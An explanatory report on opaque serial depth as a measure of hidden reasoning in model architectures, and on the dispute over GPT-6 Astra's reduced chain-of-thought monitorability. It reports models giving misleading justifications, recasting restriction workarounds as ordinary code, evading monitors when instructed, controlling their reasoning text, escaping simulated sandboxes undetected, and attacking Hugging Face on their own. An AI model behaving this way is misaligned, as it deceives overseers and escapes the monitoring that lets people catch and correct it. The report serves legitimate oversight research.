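Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or applies a function to one. Adding n numbers in pairs, for example, takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. They don't count layers, though that would be simpler, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. Normalisation could be its own layer or part of another, and an attention layer does far more in sequence than a plain multiplication by weights.

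Their example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with 0. The units in a layer work in parallel, so only operations that must run one after another count toward the serial depth.

| Layer | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
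| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. To get the opaque serial depth of a larger system, we mark every readable point in its circuit and find the longest path between readable points that doesn't pass through another one. In a model that writes out its reasoning, each written token is a readable point, so the longest unreadable path is a single forward pass, however long the answer is.

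The figure of 9 is an upper bound, because the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and a much shallower one exists here. With fixed weights, the network turns one number into another, and the graph of this function consists of straight segments. The rules allow any such function as a single operation, so the true depth is 1. This shortcut doesn't work for real language models, which take in thousands of numbers at once. Finding their shallowest circuits is generally intractable, so the published figures for them are also upper bounds.

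Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the maximum text length each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Bound divided by layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The depth depends mostly on the number of layers. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts add very little depth. In the smallest model, only four layers attend to the whole text, and doubling the text's length adds eight operations.

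Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates bounds in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. The program's results suggest that a mixture-of-experts design doesn't guarantee a lower depth. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, it gave 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the ordinary Gemma 4 31B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models, because the program gave 4,096 for a mixture and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their mixture had only 28 layers, and they measured it on a text of 512 tokens.

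### How depth grows in different designs

The measure is most useful for comparing designs, because their depths grow very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the hidden state and N the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
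| Recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thought | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of hidden states | No limit set by L, T or D |

In a network with recurrent layers, an unreadable path can move up to the next layer or along to the next token, but never back down. It can cross at most L layers and T tokens, so the formula adds L and T. Continuous thought lets the path return to the first layer after every pass, so each thought adds the depth of a full pass.

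A model with a lasting memory could store vectors during one conversation, process them further in a later one and store the result. Each round adds opaque serial depth, and nothing in the network limits the number of rounds. Memory that consists of ordinary text does not add opaque serial depth.

The formula for recurrent layers overestimates the depth of the linear ones in today's hybrid models, because a circuit can combine their updates in a tree. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba and DeltaNet as only moderately deeper than a transformer. They still find the extra depth that DeltaNet-style layers give Kimi K3 somewhat concerning.

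### Deciding what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether people can read the information at a given point in the circuit. One is to check whether an observer can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and the other is to look at what training rewarded at that point. Text from a model trained to imitate human writing probably means what it appears to mean, but a vector trained only to be useful to the next layer may mean nothing to a person.

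Redwood's version turns the second approach into a rule. Sheffield and colleagues count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- It consists only of tokens whose meanings came from that training, apart from a few with a defined purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
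- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

Training also must not send error signals back through the output, since that could gradually turn the output into a private code. Coconut's thoughts fail the test because they can be any vector. The vector that the full-bandwidth transformer sends along with each word also fails, though the words themselves may pass. The third condition rules out translating hidden states into long passages of English and back again, which would make a system appear to reason in text while the words merely stored vectors.

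DiffusionGemma, a Google model, shows how much depends on this decision. It starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that blends the vectors of the likely words there.

If these intermediate states count as unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose design DiffusionGemma adapts. If the states count as readable, the path ends after one revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

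*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives evidence for the lower figure. When the researchers limited each blended vector to words with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these words matched or resembled the final word at the same position or one nearby. The intermediate states therefore seem to be mostly guesses at the final text.

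Readable states don't always show how the model got from one to the next. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer could find that step only by looking at the intermediate states, and would still have to work out what the 3 was for.

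Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because its blended vectors aren't tokens. They expect methods for decoding hidden states to become less effective as models grow. Their classification may be right, because the two groups want to use the measure differently. Google's researchers tested a finished model and warn that different training could make similar models much harder to read. Redwood wants a rule that developers can apply before they train a model, when there are no states to examine.

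### Loops and continuous thoughts in numbers

Redwood also builds its circuits from different operations. Each may be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. One operation can multiply two inputs by fixed weights and add the results, which takes two steps under Google DeepMind's rules. This and similar savings lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so depths are comparable only when they are calculated in the same way.

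For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is again the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. Most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. Each layer has four sums over lists whose length grows with d, and one over the S tokens available to attention. The 17 covers the remaining operations.

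For example, a model might have 60 layers and a width of 8,192, and process a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| System | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, with or without written reasoning | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| All layers run twice per token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 100 continuous thoughts in a row | 100 × 5,160 | 516,000 |

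A written chain of thought doesn't raise opaque serial depth, even if it fills the whole text. Neither do a model's written summaries of its earlier work or the written messages it exchanges with other models.

Two loops give this model the same depth as an ordinary one with 120 layers, so looping doesn't necessarily make a model unusually deep. But doubling the depth is a large step by historical standards. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, while the 100 continuous thoughts reach about 30 times that.

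### How a shared cache defeats a limit on loops

Limiting loops per token doesn't limit hidden computation if passes share space in the KV cache, as they can in Huginn. Suppose a model runs ten passes per token and has five cache slots. Pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored in slot 1, pass 7 overwrites slot 2, and so on. When the token is finished, slot 1 holds results from pass 6.

The first pass on the next token reads slot 1, so it starts with information that has been through five complete passes. By the time this token reaches pass 6, the information has been through five more passes, and the following token can read it there. Every token after the first adds five passes to the longest path.

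| Tokens | Longest path with a separate slot for each pass | Longest path with five shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 passes | 10 passes |
| 2 | 10 passes | 15 passes |
| 100 | 10 passes | 505 passes |
| 1,000 | 10 passes | 5,005 passes |

With separate slots, pass 1 can read only what pass 1 stored for earlier tokens, so information never moves back to an earlier pass. With shared slots, the model still has to write tokens to continue the path, but those tokens could be filler that contains no information about the reasoning.

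Sheffield and colleagues agree that this kind of sharing makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Huginn probably makes little use of the extra path, because its developers added the sharing without training the model for it. A model that shared its cache during training could learn to use that path. A company that reports depth therefore has to calculate it for a whole response rather than a single token, using the cache arrangement the model runs with.

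### Reporting depth before training

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on AI companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a prototype more easily than a finished product.

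Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They might not need to see the design itself, because they could interview employees and give whistleblowers a way to contact them. To protect trade secrets and avoid disputes about methods, companies could report each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, and to say roughly how much of their research goes into such designs.

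OpenAI has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the forum post *What is neuralese?* ("neuralese" is slang for reasoning in hidden states) notes that outsiders have no direct evidence for claims about the total number of steps. Independent checks would provide such evidence.

A company can calculate opaque serial depth before training, which is the measure's main advantage. Sheffield and colleagues explain that it depends only on the architecture, the training method and the planned settings. Behavioural tests need a finished model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. A model may reason poorly without written steps because it isn't trying, or because it is hiding an ability. Extra training can bring out a hidden ability, but it may also teach the model a new one.

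The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* includes arguments for both approaches. The opening post proposes that companies should use a model internally only if testers, trying their best, cannot get it to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. This rule addresses the danger directly and lets a company use any architecture, provided its monitoring is good enough.

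A critic in the discussion replies that by the time anyone can run such a test, the company has already spent a great deal of money on the model and has a strong incentive to interpret doubtful results in its favour. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for. And a new architecture might do little harm at first but make hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation, so that the evidence becomes clear only once the company depends on the design. Another participant argues that removing a design from the next training run is easier once there is evidence against it.

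These arguments support using both measures, as Redwood recommends. Depth can prompt a closer look before the money is spent, and tests can show whether the finished model really hides its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four behavioural indicators, covering how natural and faithful the written reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four.

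The AI industry has partly endorsed the architectural approach. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work, until other methods offer similar insight. But the advice applies only "all else equal", which excludes cases where a loop makes the model better or cheaper. Those are mostly the cases in which developers will be tempted to use one.

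### What the number misses

Depth measures what an architecture allows, which may be far more than a trained model uses. The attractor language models could run their solver for many steps but gained almost nothing after the first. With 32 passes, Huginn runs 132 layers per token, yet it solved hardly any school maths problems without writing out its steps. More worryingly, a model can learn to do more reasoning without any change in its depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites work showing that recent frontier models increasingly combine several facts in a single forward pass.

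Some operations add a lot of depth but do very little. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which runs two long normalisation procedures. Each procedure adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But each takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it couldn't carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition and suggest that companies justify leaving out such operations case by case. That seems reasonable here, though it relies on some of the judgement that a precise measure should avoid.

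Depth is also a poor measure of how many models are reasoning together. If several agents exchange parts of their KV caches, they can share plans that no monitor can read, while the longest path grows only slightly. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation done by all the models that communicate through hidden states.

Long reinforcement learning might turn the written reasoning into garbled text, and Redwood's rule would still count every token as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will stay. They also considered requiring clean English, but companies might then train the reasoning to look good, which could make it less honest.

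A better check is to reword the reasoning and see whether the model still performs as well. If the model relied on a private code in its choice of words, rewording should destroy the code. Sheffield and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned about as much from reworded reasoning as from the original, which suggests that the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a company can run this check only after training the model.

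## GPT-6 Astra: reported recurrent depth in a frontier model

Opaque serial depth became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An unnamed source had said that the model repeats some of its layers, and OpenAI's tests showed that its written reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. OpenAI rejects part of the obvious explanation, that repeating layers moved some of the reasoning out of the text, and it hasn't published enough about the model for outsiders to check.

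### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described an innovation that improved Astra's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the innovation was recurrent depth, the kind of loop that Huginn and Koi use. The claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

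Safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write Redwood's definition of opaque serial depth, thought the reported recurrent depth, if real, could be the worst setback yet for AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

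Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He said the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". (A computation graph maps a model's operations and how they depend on one another.) He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to report how well their models can be monitored.

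OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card, a long document describing its safety tests. The card mentions "any architectural changes" but doesn't describe any.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One unnamed source. Pachocki didn't deny it |
| OpenAI limited the loop to keep the reasoning legible | Statements by OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without a published calculation |
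| Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's published tests |
| Which layers repeat, how often, and how OpenAI trained them | Not public |

The second row nearly confirms the first. But when Hashim's publication asked OpenAI for more detail, the company only referred it back to Pachocki's post.

It is also unclear what a loop adds to Astra's abilities. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but nothing public shows how much a loop contributed to that score. Kahn describes recurrent depth as a way to use less computing power per prompt. The evidence from open models is more mixed, because a loop saves memory but adds computation to every token. With two loops, Koi nearly offset the added computation by writing shorter answers. If a loop does let Astra use less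 computing power than a comparable model, shorter written reasoning, the effect that worries overseers, may be part of the reason.

### A factor of two

If Pachocki's figure is right and covers whole responses, it rules out the most worrying designs, such as long runs of continuous thoughts. Hashim argues that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would still have to write down much of its reasoning.

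The figure is compatible with a loop that runs every layer twice, but it would not be unusual for 2026. At the growth rate that Sheffield and colleagues estimate for ordinary transformers, depth would have doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra.

But to explain why Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, we need to compare Astra's depth with Sol's rather than GPT-4's. Astra could be twice as deep as Sol if Sol was no deeper than GPT-4, but if Sol was already twice as deep as GPT-4, extra depth can't explain the change.

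Pachocki also didn't specify whether his figure covers one token or a whole response, which makes a large difference if a looped model's passes share slots in the KV cache.

Even doubling a model's depth may increase its ability by much more than a factor of two. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, a transformer with 24 layers could follow about 310 shuffles of five objects. Extending their fitted line to 48 layers, far beyond the depths they tested, gives about 10,000 shuffles. This is an extreme case, because most real tasks don't split into parallel parts as neatly as shuffles do.

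### What the monitors could see

In the tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, another model acts as a monitor and has to answer a question about how Astra carried out a task. OpenAI had introduced most of these tests earlier, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. They ask the monitor to do one of three things:

- decide whether a change that the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer
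- identify the steps the model took, on problems with only a few possible solutions
- predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task

The score is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80% of true cases and leaves 90% of non-cases unflagged scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it leaves no non-cases unflagged.

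OpenAI varied what the monitor could see. The table compares the average results for Astra with those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Monitor | What it sees besides the task | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Written reasoning | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is longer |
| Actions only | Tool use and outputs | Higher |
| Full context | Written reasoning, tool use and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

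Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The shorter ones often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and its scores are lower in almost every test. In three of the tests where Astra did worse, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar, longer lengths.

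In two other tests, the gap remained even in long chains of thought. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifts Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gives a justification that looks independent of that opinion. This is a more serious failure than a short chain of thought, which an overseer can at least notice. In the other, Astra described some programming shortcuts as ordinary ways of organising code, whereas Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI considers Astra's wording less clear, and consistent with motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

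The actions-only monitor's better results are only partly reassuring. In two tests, Astra made a real improvement by acknowledging outside influences more often in its final answers. In another, it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, and some of the remaining difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. The actions-only monitor remains much weaker overall than one that can read the reasoning. If a model does badly on a test, its actions may not show whether it failed or held back on purpose.

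When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that need written steps. This supports the argument from necessity, that long serial work has to pass through the text. However, the need for written steps offers less protection against hidden reasoning as models become able to do more tasks without them.

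OpenAI released Astra despite these results because other tests suggested it behaves better. On 54,218 simulated tasks based on employees' use of its coding tool, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A monitor model produced those flags too, so some of the drop could reflect cases it missed. OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning, which would make the monitor less likely to miss the worst cases.

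The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also examined Astra before its release. AISI could generally understand the raw reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. It planned to use summaries of the reasoning for monitoring in its cybersecurity tests, but in long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning had no summary. An outside overseer may therefore have less to read than OpenAI does.

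### Control over the written reasoning

A model that can control what appears in its chain of thought could in principle leave out anything incriminating. OpenAI measures this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. The rates below show how often the models followed the instruction in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

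| Model | Share that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models were told to alternate between capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 used much of its reasoning to work out whether and how to follow the instruction, then failed to follow it. Astra followed it from the first word. In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it then gave the right answer. This shows that a chain of thought can have little to do with the answer, but not that Astra can hide a long calculation, because the question only required recalling a fact.

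AISI found a similar increase in its own test, in which Sol followed the instruction in 48% of samples and Astra in 93%. In both sets of results, control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found low control in frontier models and called this good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but it fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. Astra's control instead rose during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

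These scores measure an ability under instruction, and a model may have the ability without using it to deceive anyone. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depends on the kind of instruction and on the monitoring test. A jump from 16.1% to 60.9% is a warning, but it doesn't show how many cases monitoring would miss.

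### Mathematics without written steps

Silent reasoning matters more directly, because a model doesn't have to write down anything it can work out in its hidden states. AISI measured silent reasoning with competition mathematics problems that the models had to answer without writing any steps. A model's time horizon is the estimated time a person needs to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, about 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes.

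*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports later figures from AISI. They put Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes, measured by how long strong competition students would need, while no earlier model had exceeded about 6 minutes. The two sets of figures differ in detail, but both show a large jump.

AISI warned that some of the problems, or ones very like them, may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. Minutes of human work are also a poor measure of serial depth. A student may spend half an hour looking for the right idea and need only a few steps to apply it, so a model that has learned to recognise the idea could skip most of that search without any extra depth.

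OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests. With reasoning turned off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and couldn't write out any steps. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to users, which limits how often Astra will run without written reasoning, but the model can still write very little when reasoning is on.

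### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI is "quite confident" that the rise in control is not "differentially due to any architectural changes". It is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought, and it is still investigating the cause. The statement about architecture covers only control over written reasoning, while most of the drop in monitorability came from reasoning that was short or missing. OpenAI also found that control rose along with silent ability, so a loop that improved silent reasoning could have had an indirect effect on both.

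OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) separates the causes more clearly. Wang and colleagues found that silent reasoning improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

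This supports Pachocki's prediction that monitoring would become harder anyway. It also weakens any claim that architecture is irrelevant, since OpenAI's own researchers list architecture among the causes of better silent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence on the subject, likewise argues that lower perplexity reliably improves silent reasoning and that a loop like the one reported in Astra can add to the effect.

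Better pretraining and a loop overlap as explanations. In the Parcae experiments, looped models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of weights, so a loop can help lower perplexity. Researchers who plotted silent reasoning against perplexity would then credit pretraining with an improvement that came partly from the architecture. To isolate the loop's effect, they would have to test whether looped models reason better in silence than ordinary models with the same perplexity. Saunshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in small looped models, which did better on word problems than expected from their perplexity.

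Evidence from open models is mixed. Koi wrote about a third less text with four loops than with one, which resembles Astra's short chains of thought. But Huginn solved hardly any school maths problems without written steps, so a loop alone doesn't produce anything like Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two Ouro models on eight tasks with different numbers of loops. On most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed about the same, and neither its length nor the model's accuracy accounted for the changes in monitorability between four and eight loops. Loops therefore don't seem to affect Ouro's monitorability by shortening its text, as they would have to in Astra if they caused most of its decline in monitorability. However, Ouro trained mostly with four loops, and a model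 trained with its loop at a much larger scale might learn to write less.

Stronger pretraining probably explains much of Astra's silent ability. If Astra also has a loop, the public evidence can't show whether it added a little or a lot.

### What OpenAI could disclose

The best evidence of the loop's effect would be a comparison between Astra and a version without the loop, trained on the same data. Training a full-size version for this comparison alone would be far too expensive, but OpenAI probably trained smaller models of both kinds while deciding on the design. Publishing those models' silent reasoning scores, the length of their written reasoning and their monitorability would show what the loop does when little else changes.

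If Astra can run with fewer repetitions, as Koi can, an easier test would be for OpenAI to repeat its monitoring tests at each setting. If Astra wrote much more reasoning with fewer repetitions, that would suggest that the loop had replaced some of its written reasoning. But a model trained for one depth often works badly at another, so Astra might write more only because it makes more mistakes.

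Comparing the depths of Sol and Astra, calculated in the same way and for a whole response, would also help. Nearly equal depths would seriously weaken the extra-depth explanation. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish a graph of how silent reasoning varies with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. That graph would be most useful for the dispute over Astra if it marked which models contain a loop.

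Training data could complicate all of these comparisons, because a model can learn from text that another model wrote, a process called distillation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model might pick up habits from a deeper one this way, including skills it could not have learned by itself. They therefore want companies to disclose when they use models with high opaque depth as teachers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests organising the behavioural results by treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions. Each condition has its own indicator, so the first to fail shows where monitoring broke down. That would distinguish a model that doesn't write its reasoning down from one that writes something misleading.

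### The same trend in other models

Other models besides Astra have also become harder to oversee. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post published on 2 December, AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its pre-release tests of frontier models. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties weakened faster than they had expected.

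According to 凤凰网, when researchers explicitly told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

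The sandbox result matters because monitoring a model's actions is the most obvious fallback when its written reasoning becomes less informative. The result also shows that the problem isn't limited to one company. Whether loops cause the problem remains unclear from this test, because the monitor couldn't read the reasoning.

### Alternatives to reading the chain of thought

OpenAI concludes from its Astra results that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. For now, it has extended full-context monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools, including training runs and customer use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as an extra layer of protection and the model's own alignment as the main one.

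For the longer term, the system card lists several alternatives, including activation monitoring, which examines the network's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its text. Researchers record these states on examples where they know whether the model is behaving in a certain way, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer, and train a small classifier to detect that behavior. The classifier can then check new hidden states while the model works. This doesn't require written steps, so it could also cover the passes of a loop.

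The classifier is limited by the examples available to train it. Researchers can collect thousands of wrong answers by telling a model to give them, but they have few examples of a model scheming on its own, and the two may look different inside the network. The decoding work on Coconut had a similar limit, since it succeeded only on arithmetic. A classifier can also flag a problem without explaining it, whereas a suspicious sentence often helps an investigator decide what to look for next.

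Another proposal is confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. These are easy to read, but they depend on the model's honesty. OpenAI also wants to find training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things, and to learn whether it can reverse the rise in control in future models. It says it is unsure whether any of this will preserve its confidence in monitoring.

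Critics are less hopeful. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has "no promising backup plan" and that, within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. That forecast may be too pessimistic, because monitors still did better on Astra's longer chains of thought, and harder tasks still tend to need longer chains. But this advantage depends on the model continuing to write at length.

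OpenAI has committed not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up outside its training. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't yet tell how close Astra came to it.
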